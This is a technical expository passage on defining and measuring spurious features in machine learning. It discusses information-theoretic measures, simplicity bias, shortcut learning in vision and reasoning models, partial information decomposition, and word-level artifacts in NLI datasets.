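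Zhou and colleagues use the information bottleneck to connect the theorem, which is about exact minimal sufficient statistics, to the trained networks in the experiments. Ordinary training rewards a representation for predicting the label, which corresponds to a large I(T;Y). To obtain the other half of the objective, a small I(X;T), they assume that the model's probability for an input is proportional to a power of the probability of its representation. They acknowledge that researchers usually don't model the input distribution, and they rely on earlier work suggesting that networks compress their representations anyway. Later studies recovered background and texture information from trained networks, which suggests that this compression is far from complete, so the theorem is best read as describing an idealized learner.

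### When the shape is unreliable

The theorem requires label probabilities to stay fixed, and they can easily change. Suppose that the pictures are hard to make out, so the apparent shape matches the true animal only 90% of the time. The background matches it 95% of the time in training and 50% of the time under the ideal distribution, and the two cues err independently. Now take a picture of what looks like a cow on sand. In training, the relative weight of a real cow is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and that of a real camel is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability that the background is right is therefore

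0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68

Under the ideal distribution the background is uninformative, so this probability is 0.10, the chance that the shape is wrong. The same calculation for all four inputs gives the following.

| Input | Chance of "cow" in training | Chance of "cow" under the ideal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cow shape, pasture | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cow shape, sand | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Camel shape, pasture | 0.68 | 0.10 |
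| Camel shape, sand | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The label probabilities have shifted, so this is no longer covariate shift and the theorem does not apply. Its conclusion is also false here, because T_train separates all four inputs while T_ideal merges the backgrounds, so H_train(T_train|T_ideal) is 0.58 bits. The most accurate classifier for the training distribution follows the background when the cues conflict. It is right 95% of the time in training but 50% of the time under the ideal distribution, while a classifier that uses only shape is right 90% of the time under both. All four combinations of shape and background occur in training, so full support does not prevent the problem, and more data of the same kind would not solve it.

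Shapes were also unreliable in the earlier example with blurred pictures, but the theorem applied there because the background depended only on the visible shape and so added no further information about the label. Here the background depends on the true animal. This seems a more natural assumption for photographs, since blurring a picture of a cow doesn't change where the cow was standing.

Ahuja and colleagues call core features "fully informative" if the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and "partially informative" otherwise. They think core features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, because the labeller looks at the object and ignores the background. Blurred objects are a rare exception, because labellers may use the background to identify them.

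Whether the core feature fully determines the label affects which remedies work. Ahuja and colleagues describe two versions of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with the label. In the first, the labels contain noise and the colour adds information that the digit lacks. In the second, the digit fully determines the label. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a predictor that is optimal in every training environment at once. It did much better than ordinary training on the first version and no better on the second. Because the digit determines the label in the second version, a classifier can give some weight to the colour and still make no mistakes in any training environment, so it also meets the method's condition.

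Waterbirds is also fully informative at the level of birds and backgrounds, because the species determines the label and the training set contains all four combinations of bird type and background. An exact learner would ignore the background, yet the standard network trained by Sagawa and colleagues did far worse on its worst group than on average. Part of the explanation may be that the training images cover very little of the space of possible images, but the training process also favors some solutions over others.

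### Simpler features come first

The clearest example of such a preference comes from a dataset in which two features predict the label equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Shah and colleagues built it in 2020 by joining pairs of images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either image alone was enough to predict the label, but every network they trained based its predictions entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change them. Larger networks and ensembles of networks showed the same preference. The 2026 paper examined the strongest components of what such networks learn and found that these components generally do respond to the photographs.

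Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, base a definition on this preference. They call a feature simple if a model much smaller than the usual ones for the task can learn it well, and they define spurious features as simple features that are reasonably correlated with the label. To check that this definition fits standard datasets, they trained small models to recognize the shortcut cue and the core feature separately. They used a linear classifier for the digits and a shallow image network for the birds.

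| Dataset | Small model, shortcut cue | Small model, core feature | Usual model, core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 100% | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds | 78.4% | 60.4% | 96.2% |

When trained on the actual Waterbirds task, the small model reached 93.3% accuracy on the training data and 54.9% on a balanced test set, as expected if it relied mostly on the background.

This definition doesn't require an ideal distribution or a list of spurious attributes. However, it also covers legitimate features that happen to be simple, such as the colour of a traffic light, and Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that the features they call spurious may be relevant to the task. The definition also depends on the choice of small model, much as usable information depends on the chosen family of predictors. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender,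 the two features were about equally complex.

Their remedy is to train the small model first and then penalize the main model for resembling it. The quantity to minimize is

training error + λ × I(M; M_s | Y)

where M and M_s are the predictions of the main and small models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The information is conditional on the label because two accurate models will always agree to some extent. Suppose that the small model predicts from the background, which is right 95% of the time, and that shape always determines the label. A main model that also uses the background has a penalty of H(A|Y) ≈ 0.29 bits, while one that uses the shape has a penalty of zero, since its predictions don't vary within a class.

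If the background always matches the label in training, it doesn't vary within a class, so the penalty is zero for both models and doesn't break the tie. The penalty used in practice may still have some effect because it uses smoothed outputs, which can differ within a class. The method improved robustness on several datasets but made little difference to worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the assumption about simplicity fails.

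Two other results suggest why ordinary training favours the shortcut in the first place. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified network that it learns the spurious feature faster at first if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, and α measures how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, a spurious feature about 11% stronger than the core feature is enough.

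*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that linear models can keep relying on a shortcut even when the core feature determines the label perfectly. Standard training on separable data favours large margins, meaning that it puts examples far on the correct side of the boundary. Using the shortcut along with the core feature can enlarge these margins. In the same setting, models that give every example the same margin depend only on the core feature.

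Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when the switch should happen. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a predictor is

bits to describe the predictor + N × average bits per label that it leaves unexplained

where N is the number of training examples. The first term favours simple predictors, while the second grows with the data and favours accurate ones. Suppose again that shape is always right and background is right 95% of the time, and that the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. It saves 0.29 bits per label, so it becomes the cheaper choice after about 3,500 examples. If the background is right 99% of the time, the saving is only 0.08 bits and the switch comes after about 12,400 examples. If the background is always right, the switch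 never comes.

In the example with unreliable shapes, by contrast, the background is both simpler and more accurate than the shape, so a predictor that uses shape alone is never favored. With enough data, the favored predictor uses both cues, which reduces the uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.17 bits per label. Marty and colleagues also consider a case in which the core feature is simpler than the most accurate predictor. More data then makes a model less robust, because complicated cues specific to the training environments eventually become worth learning.

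One test of the theory used coloured digits with a small watermark that a network could use only by memorizing many patterns. Networks trained on more data came to rely on different features, and the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which they changed had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. They relied most on the digit at intermediate sizes, after the colour had lost its advantage and before the watermark gained one.

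The complexity estimates came from how quickly the same kind of network learned each feature by itself. So the experiment shows that ease of learning in isolation predicts which feature a network will use when several are available, but it doesn't explain what makes a feature easy to learn.

### A proof for XOR data

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) explains in detail why this happens for one kind of data. Each input has d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR rule), so neither value is informative by itself, as with the two coins earlier. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are noise.

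The model is a network with one hidden layer, trained by minibatch gradient descent. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly as the input length d grows. Training lasts about as long as it would take to learn XOR without the shortcut. With high probability, accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it doesn't.

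The proof follows the weights through training.

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
2. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR pattern can grow at a similar relative rate, but they receive a smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d, because the pattern is invisible in either value alone.
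3. Once the shortcut gives large margins on most examples, those examples have little further effect on the weights. The XOR weights then almost stop growing, although the network hasn't learned the rule.

Both conditions of the corollary hold for this data because every input has a nonzero probability and the labelling rule never changes. The exact minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the value of XOR, which does not include the shortcut. The network still learns the shortcut, so in this case the bias comes from the training process rather than from ambiguity in the data.

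If λ stays constant as d grows, the network may eventually learn the rule. In simulations with 100 input values, when exceptions were common enough, some hidden units learned the XOR pattern and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. Other units still encoded the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this case only for a simplified model with one hidden unit. In that model, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ) once the shortcut weight has settled. Reducing λ, the fraction of exceptions in the data, from 5% to 1% makes this growth about three times slower.

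### Comparing two features by a model's errors

The preference for simple features is a property of the model as well as the data, which suggests defining shortcuts by how a particular model behaves. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, do this by comparing two features on pairs of inputs. To score the background, take pairs that have different backgrounds but the same shape, and compute

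Score = average of [same prediction] − [same true label]

where each bracket is 1 if the two inputs agree in that respect and 0 if they don't. The score for shape uses pairs with different shapes but the same background. The background is a shortcut relative to shape if its score is lower, and the shortcut bias is half the difference between the scores. With four equally common combinations of shape and background, three possible models give the following results.

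| Model | Score for background | Score for shape | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts "cow" only for a cow on pasture | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicts from background | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the conditional-entropy test, this definition concerns what a model uses, so a network that stores the background but doesn't use it to predict has a shortcut bias of zero. The comparison also requires conflicting pairs. If the background always matches the label, the training data contain none, and someone has to collect or construct them.

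Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that divides the inputs exactly as the label does, and they prove that it can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. Inputs that differ in the core feature have different labels, so the second bracket is 0 and the core feature's score cannot be negative. The other feature's score uses pairs that agree in the core feature. These pairs have the same label, so the second bracket is 1 and the score cannot be positive.

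They also prove that if a core feature exists and a model's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, some feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature. This follows almost directly from the definition. If the model doesn't give every input the same label, its own prediction can serve as the feature. On pairs where the prediction differs but the true label is the same, its score is −1 and the core feature's score is +1. The prediction is therefore a shortcut with the maximum bias of 1, even if the model's errors are random and unrelated to any recognizable cue. The definition is more useful for comparing two features chosen in advance.

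Li and colleagues use it in this way to follow training on Colored MNIST. The networks learned the colour first and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Using smaller batches reduced the bias. They explain the effect of batch size by assuming that a network contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. This effect does not necessarily conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that training in batches leads to the shortcut, because that proof requires very large batches, which reduce the randomness that Li and colleagues consider helpful.

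### A bound for language-model reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, apply similar ideas to language models that learn from rewards for correct final answers. They divide a problem into a causal feature C, the reasoning it requires, and a shortcut feature S, such as familiar wording. They make two main assumptions:

- In training, the reward is independent of C once S is known.
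- S is much easier to learn than C.

They conclude that training favours a representation that depends on S alone. For a model of this kind, let η be the share of the space of problems in which the shortcut agrees with correct reasoning, and let δ be the smallest average loss elsewhere. The total loss on new problems is a weighted average of the losses in the two regions, and the first cannot be negative, so

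loss on new problems ≥ (1 − η) × δ

With η = 0.8 and δ = 1 bit, the loss is at least 0.2 bits. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so adding more of the same kind does not lower it.

The bound is sound for a model that uses only the shortcut, but the argument that a model does this depends mostly on the assumptions. The first assumption holds when the background always matches the label, because shape then adds no information about the label. But the background also adds none once the shape is known, so only the assumption about ease of learning favours the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time and correct reasoning always works, the first assumption fails because reasoning would earn more reward.

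To test the theory, Chen and colleagues rewrote 472 competition mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. They compared models given feedback on final answers with models given feedback on each step.

| Model | Feedback | Accuracy with standard rules | Accuracy with altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
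| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models trained on final answers often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the internal states of the two larger models, using problems in which a symbol's appearance and its meaning varied independently (a plus sign might stand for multiplication). In the models trained on final answers, the classifiers identified the symbol almost perfectly but the operation at close to chance. In the models trained with feedback on each step, the operation was easier to recover from the deeper layers.

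These results fit the theory but don't test the bound itself, because Chen and colleagues did not measure η or δ. The shortcut is also unusual because the standard order of operations is the correct rule for ordinary mathematics, and the models had learned it long before they received any rewards. All three models are small by current standards, and the researchers note that the pattern may differ in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

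## What a cue adds about the label beyond the core features

If an animal's apparent shape is right only 90% of the time, and the background matches the true animal 95% of the time, the background helps even a model that already uses shape. It stops helping when backgrounds no longer match animals. Several definitions of spurious features build on this difference by comparing the information a cue carries about the label with the information in the core features.

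### Informative in training, uninformative in deployment

Under the definition of Tanaka and colleagues, a spurious cue A adds information about the label Y beyond the core features C in training but not in deployment, when the model is in use. In terms of conditional mutual information, the two conditions are

I_train(Y;A|C) > 0 and I_deploy(Y;A|C) = 0

In the noisy example, C is the apparent shape. Knowing the shape leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the animal, and knowing the background as well leaves 0.17 bits, so the background adds 0.30 bits in training. If we treat the ideal distribution as the deployment distribution, the background adds no information in deployment, so both conditions hold and the background is spurious.

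A deployment distribution is more concrete than an ideal one, because a developer can often collect data from it. But whether a feature counts as spurious then depends on where the model is used. The same background could be spurious for a model used worldwide and legitimate for one that only processes pictures from a single farm.

Tanaka and colleagues also show how reliance on a spurious cue increases error. Let h be the model's output, and let h̄ be that output averaged over the cue, so that h̄ depends only on the core features. Under the deployment distribution,

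average of (h − Y)² = average of (h̄ − Y)² + average of (h − h̄)²

The last term is the variation in the output that comes from the cue. It can't be negative, so averaging out the cue never increases the error. The equation holds only if the second condition is met exactly. If the background were even weakly linked to the label in deployment, ignoring it could increase the error.

Suppose a model has learned the correct probabilities for the biased training data, which are 0.99 for a cow shape on pasture and 0.32 for a cow shape on sand. Under the ideal distribution, its mean squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. Averaging its predictions over backgrounds gives 0.66 for every cow shape and lowers the error to 0.15, still well above the 0.09 of a model that answers 0.90 for every cow shape. Removing the cue from a biased model's output therefore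 removes only part of the excess error, because the biased training has also distorted how much weight the model gives to the shape.

### A test where the irrelevant information is known

Tanaka and colleagues' models predict which of two optimization algorithms will win on a function, using features computed from 500 sampled points. Stretching the function's values without changing their order cannot affect which algorithm wins, so the researchers could test directly for shortcuts.

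Their Rubber Ruler Test works as follows.

1. Train the model on 2,400 problems, consisting of 100 variants of each of 24 standard benchmark functions.
2. Take 240 other variants of the same functions and apply a random increasing curve to the values of each.
3. Run the algorithms again on the stretched problems.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the new results.

The third step confirmed that the correct answers were identical on all 240 problems. Of the 59 features, 23 changed and 36 stayed the same, because those 36 depend only on the positions of the sampled points or on the order of their values. The following table gives R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model explains. An R² of 1 means the model predicts every answer exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

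| Features available to the model | R² on original problems | R² on stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 features | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| The 36 unchanging features | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All 59, computed from ranks instead of values | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both the value-based and rank-based versions | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The first two rows show the shortcut described earlier. The last row is more surprising, because that model had all the rank-based features that gave a steady 0.66 and still fell to 0.25. It did not rely on the robust features even though they were available. The definition explains this result, because the value-based features add information in training even when the others are present, so training for accuracy favors using them.

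With both versions of the features, adding stretched copies of the training problems raised R² to 0.69 on problems stretched in ways that training had not included, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.76 on the original problems. Doubling the training set with new, unstretched problems instead gave an R² of at most 0.27 on the stretched problems.

The drop also appeared with two other kinds of model and with four further draws of the random curves, which gave an R² between −0.04 and 0.13 on the stretched problems. The 0.22 advantage of the unchanging features is less certain. Its 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.34 for these 24 functions, but −0.10 to 0.62 after also accounting for the choice of functions. None of the models could predict results on a function missing from training, where the median R² was negative in every condition.

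That last result suggests that the shortcut was recognizing the function. The test problems are variants of functions the model has already encountered, so a feature that helps recognize the function also helps predict the winner. The scale of the values probably helps with this, even though the algorithms ignore it.

The experiment also shows that whether a cue is spurious depends on the choice of core features. If C included the order of the function's values at every point, it would determine how the algorithms behave, so the scale could add no information and would not be spurious under the definition. With 500 sampled points summarized in a few dozen numbers, C is incomplete, and the scale supplies some of the missing information. Poor measurement of the core features can therefore make a cue spurious. In the opposite case, described earlier, the shape is perfectly informative, so even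 a background that matches every training label does not meet the definition.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Some of the 0.30 bits that the background adds in the noisy example are available from the background alone and missing from the shape. The rest are available only from comparing the two, for instance when they disagree and the shape becomes less trustworthy. Partial information decomposition separates these parts by dividing the information that two sources together carry about a target into four nonnegative amounts. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) characterizes each amount by which ordinary mutual informations include it, and the same scheme is applied here to core features and a cue.

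| Part | In I(Y;C), core alone | In I(Y;A), cue alone | In I(Y;A,C), both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unique to the core features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unique to the cue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Synergistic | No | No | Yes |

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses an example with a three-bit target. Three independent coin tosses can serve as such a target. The first source contains toss 1, toss 2 and a scrambled version of toss 3. The second contains toss 2 and the random key that unscrambles toss 3. Toss 1 is unique to the first source, toss 2 is redundant, and toss 3 is synergistic because neither the scrambled toss nor the key alone gives any information about it.

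Subtracting the first column of the table from the third gives

I(Y;A|C) = unique information in A + synergistic information

The columns provide only three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts needs its own definition. Bertschinger and colleagues proposed the usual one in 2014. It defines the unique information in the cue as

Uni(Y:A|C) = the minimum of I_Q(Y;A|C) over all distributions Q that keep p(Y,A) and p(Y,C)

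Each Q preserves the label's joint distribution with the cue and its joint distribution with the core features, but can change how the cue and the core features depend on each other. If some Q removes part of the added information, that part depended on combining the cue with the core features and counts as synergy. The part that remains under every Q is unique to the cue.

The unique information in A is zero exactly when one can use C and some added randomness to produce an imitation of A that is related to the label in the same way as A. Statisticians then call C Blackwell sufficient for A, after David Blackwell, who studied such comparisons in the 1950s. Blackwell's theorem implies that someone who sees only C can then do at least as well as someone who sees only A in any decision about the label, however mistakes are penalized. If the unique information is positive, the person who sees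 only A does better in at least one such decision.

### The noisy example, decomposed

With shape right 90% of the time and background 95%, the background alone gives 0.71 bits about the animal and the shape alone gives 0.53. To find the unique information, look for a rearrangement in which the background adds as little as possible to the shape. One choice is to generate the apparent shape from the background, reversing it one time in 18. The shape is then still right 90% of the time:

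0.95 × 17/18 + 0.05 × 1/18 = 0.90

In this rearranged world, the shape is only a noisy copy of the background, so someone who knows the background learns nothing more about the animal from the shape. The uncertainty about the animal is 0.47 bits given the shape and 0.29 bits given both, so the background adds 0.18 bits. No rearrangement can give less, because the shape and background together provide at least as much information as the background alone, which provides 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 bits more than the shape. The 0.30 bits of conditional mutual information therefore consist of 0.18 unique bits and 0.12 synergistic bits, and all 0.53 bits that the shape provides are redundant.

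If the background's reliability drops to 85%, its unique information is zero, because someone who knows only the shape can imitate such a background by reversing the shape one time in 16. Conditional mutual information is still 0.15 bits, all of it synergistic. The best probabilities for the training distribution are as follows.

| Input | Chance of "cow" in training | Chance of "cow" under the ideal distribution |
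|---|---|---|
| Cow shape, pasture | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Cow shape, sand | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Camel shape, pasture | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Camel shape, sand | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A model that chooses the more likely label will follow the shape on all four inputs, and its accuracy is 90% under both distributions. But its probabilities depend heavily on the background, so someone who acts only when the probability of "cow" is above 0.7 would treat cows on pasture and cows on sand differently. The model's average loss per label is 0.32 bits in training and 0.68 bits under the ideal distribution, compared with 0.47 bits under both for a model that uses only the shape.

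So zero unique information does not make a background harmless. Blackwell's comparison is between having the shape and having the background, but a network has both, so the relevant comparison is between the shape alone and the shape plus the background. Conditional mutual information measures how much the background adds about the label once the shape is known. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* uses it to measure bias in a model's features and to derive a training penalty. The paper objects to bias measures based on accuracy or output scores because a model can improve them by trivially adjusting its predictions.

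Conditional mutual information can be large even when a cue isn't spurious, as the XOR rule shows. Suppose the label records whether a scene is typical, meaning a cow on pasture or a camel on sand, and all four combinations are equally common. As with the two matching coins earlier, the background alone gives no information about this label but adds 1 bit once the shape is known. Unique information cannot exceed what the background gives alone, so it is zero, and the whole bit is synergistic. The background is part of the task here. A large conditional mutual information in the training data doesn't show that a cue is spurious unless the added information also disappears in deployment.

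The division between unique and synergistic bits also depends on the chosen definition. When a target consists of two independent bits and each source provides one of them, Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy classifies one bit of information as redundant, although the sources share no information. According to *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches without agreeing on which is best.

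The minimization above can also give odd answers. If the shape and the background are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they can have the same statistical relationship to the label, and the minimization then assigns neither any unique information, even though they err on different pictures. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) discusses an example with a similar outcome. The minimization and several other measures treat its two sources as interchangeable, while some alternatives assign them no redundancy. Only two of the measures compared there, one of them the paper's own proposal, assign both redundant and unique information. Conditional mutual information is the same under all these approaches, which is a practical reason to report it alongside any decomposition.

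### Estimating unique information from images

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use the decomposition to assess a dataset before training. They interpret unique information as meaning that the best classifier needs that feature, redundancy as meaning that either feature suffices, and synergy as meaning that the classifier needs both. In their 2024 paper, they equated a dataset's spuriousness with the unique information in its background. In the 2025 version, they examine several candidate measures on simple examples and counterexamples, then propose a new one based on the decomposition. They found that it agreed with worst-group accuracy across six benchmark datasets.

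An image has many thousands of pixel values, too many for anyone to tabulate their joint distribution with a label. The 2024 paper describes a way to reduce each image to a few categories.

1. A mask separates the bird (the core) from the background (the cue).
2. For each of the two parts, a network called an autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers z and learns to rebuild the image from them.
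3. The same network sorts the compressed images into clusters. Image i belongs to cluster j with a weight proportional to 1/(1 + ‖z_i − μ_j‖²), where μ_j is the cluster's centre. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a multiple γ of a second term, which pushes these weights towards a sharper version of themselves so that each image settles into one cluster.
4. Every picture is now a triple of bird cluster, background cluster and label. Counting the triples gives a joint distribution small enough for standard software to carry out the minimization.

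The researchers tried this on Waterbirds and on two versions of Dominoes, whose images join a vehicle (the core) to a handwritten digit (the cue). They also changed each dataset in three separate ways: balancing the four groups, replacing each background with the sum of a land scene and a water scene, or replacing it with half of each scene, placed side by side. For Dominoes, they mixed the digits in a similar way. They trained a standard image network on each version and tested it on unmodified images. The table gives the unique information in the background or digit, followed by the network's worst-group accuracy.

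| Training data | Waterbirds | Dominoes 1.0 | Dominoes 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.167 bits, 29.8% | 0.173 bits, 90.7% | 0.562 bits, 79.8% |
| Balanced | 0.0001 bits, 86.6% | 0.0002 bits, 91.4% | 0.246 bits, 86.9% |
| Two backgrounds summed | <0.0001 bits, 89.9% | <0.0001 bits, 94.7% | <0.0001 bits, 85.5% |
| Half of each background | <0.0001 bits, 93.0% | <0.0001 bits, 96.5% | <0.0001 bits, 87.4% |

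Within each dataset, worst-group accuracy is generally higher when unique information is lower. The one exception is that balancing Dominoes 2.0 left far more unique information than summing its digits but gave slightly better worst-group accuracy. The figures are not comparable between datasets. Unbalanced Waterbirds and unbalanced Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same unique information, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 61 percentage points.

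These comparisons are also a weak test of unique information in particular, because a much simpler measure, the mutual information between background and label, would have fallen in the same way. Balancing the groups makes the background independent of the label, and mixing the backgrounds removes most of the difference between land and water. Both changes lower the mutual information, which is an upper bound on unique information. In the balanced version of Dominoes 2.0, the exact unique information for the digit itself would be zero, so the remaining 0.246 bits are hard to explain except as an error in the estimate or an imbalance in something other than which digit appears.

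The estimates for the bird are less accurate. In Waterbirds the species determines the label, so one can calculate the exact decomposition from the number of images in each of the four groups. The estimated decomposition differs from the exact one in almost every part.

| Waterbirds training data, in bits | Redundant | Unique to background | Unique to bird | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, using the true type of bird | 0.54 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
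| Estimate, using clusters of images | 0.006 | 0.167 | <0.0001 | 0.018 |

According to the estimate, the bird's appearance supplies about 0.006 of the 0.78 bits needed to determine the label. This figure is probably so low because of how the birds are clustered. The autoencoder groups them by features that help it reconstruct their images, such as size, colour and pose, without using the labels. Since the bird clusters retain hardly any label information, nearly all the label information in the background clusters appears unique to them.

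Clustering also discards most of the information about the label in the balanced data, where the four parts add up to 0.035 bits. A network that labels at least 86.6% of every group correctly must extract at least 0.43 bits about the label when both labels are equally common, which is more than ten times as much.

One could defend the estimate as a measure of how easily a learner can use each source, which is a different quantity from the unique information in the dataset and would change with the autoencoder or the number of clusters. Backgrounds are easier to sort than birds, and networks tend to learn them first. On that view, the 0.167 bits reflect how much easier the background is to learn than the bird, which is worth knowing before training. The 2024 paper warns that small changes to a dataset can greatly affect the results, and that separating core from spurious features is not always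 straightforward.

The researchers also present heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In their examples, the maps highlight the background for the network trained on unbalanced Waterbirds and the bird for the one trained on balanced data. However, *Decompose and Compose* (2024) averaged similar maps over whole training sets and found that networks trained in the standard way generally attended more to the bird on Waterbirds and more to the digit on Dominoes. The selected images therefore probably overstate how much a typical Waterbirds network attends to the background, though a network that attends mostly to the bird can still classify difficult images by their background.

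### The measures side by side

The next table shows each measure for two-valued versions of the cues discussed so far. The apparent shape is the core feature, and the ideal distribution serves as deployment. The information measures after the first column of numbers refer to the training data.

| Cue | H_ideal(A\|C) | Redundant | I(Y;A\|C) | Unique | Meets the training and deployment conditions |
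|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera grain unrelated to the label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Background 95% reliable, shape always right | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Background 85% reliable, shape 90% | 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0 | Yes |
| Background 90% reliable, shape 90% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 | Yes |
| Background 95% reliable, shape 90% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Background in the "typical scene" task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

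The conditional entropy is 1 bit in every row because it measures only what a representation stores, which is what matters to an engineer who wants to erase all background information from it.

Conditional mutual information is the right quantity for predicting what an ideal learner with plenty of data would do, since it is positive exactly when the best training-set probabilities depend on the cue as well as the core features. Pairing it with the same quantity in deployment separates the biased backgrounds from the typical-scene task, where the dependence persists in deployment. Unique information shows only whether the cue alone would ever be a better basis for a decision than the core features alone. That could help someone choose between two sensors or decide whether to crop the background out of a dataset, but it misses two of the three rows in which the background is spurious by the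 paired condition.

The second row is the closest to Waterbirds, and every measure of added information is zero there, yet real networks trained on Waterbirds still rely on the background. The row also has 0.71 bits of redundancy, which is information that a network can get from either source. Redundancy alone doesn't indicate a problem, since a bird's beak and feet are redundant in the same way. Which source a network uses depends on how easily it learns each one, and none of these quantities measures that.

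## Negation, word overlap and names: where definitions disagree on language

Sentences are harder than photographs to divide into core and spurious parts. Sagawa and colleagues could paste a bird onto a new background without changing the kind of bird. The word "not" in a hypothesis may reflect a crowd worker's habit when writing contradictions, but it is also part of the hypothesis's meaning. Definitions that agree on whether a grass background is spurious therefore disagree on whether negation is.

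### Treating every single-word correlation as spurious

The strictest proposal comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i

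where x_i records whether a particular word is present. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse it. A system that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write, not how words combine. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for reviews. Their objection is that it lets a system score well on a test of understanding without understanding much.

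Real datasets depart from this condition because people choose what to write. Gardner and colleagues model the choice as rejection sampling. A person draws an example from an unbiased distribution, and if it contains the word and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Before any rejection, half of the examples containing the word have each label. All those with label 1 survive, but only a fraction 1 − r of those with label 0 do, so the share with label 1 becomes

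(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r = 0, about 0.53 when r = 0.1, and 1 when r = 1. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share unchanged but makes the bias easier to detect. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of the label among n occurrences of the word and p₀ is the share expected without bias. With two labels and r = 0.1, z reaches 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. A larger dataset will therefore contain more detectable artifacts even if its writers are no more biased.

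Gardner and colleagues applied this test to the words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because there are three labels. Correcting for testing 28,000 words raised the threshold to a z of about 5, but a very large number of words still exceeded it. Some, such as "nobody", were familiar from earlier work. But "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest for entailment. Earlier studies had ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, a method that misses common words that are only weakly predictive.

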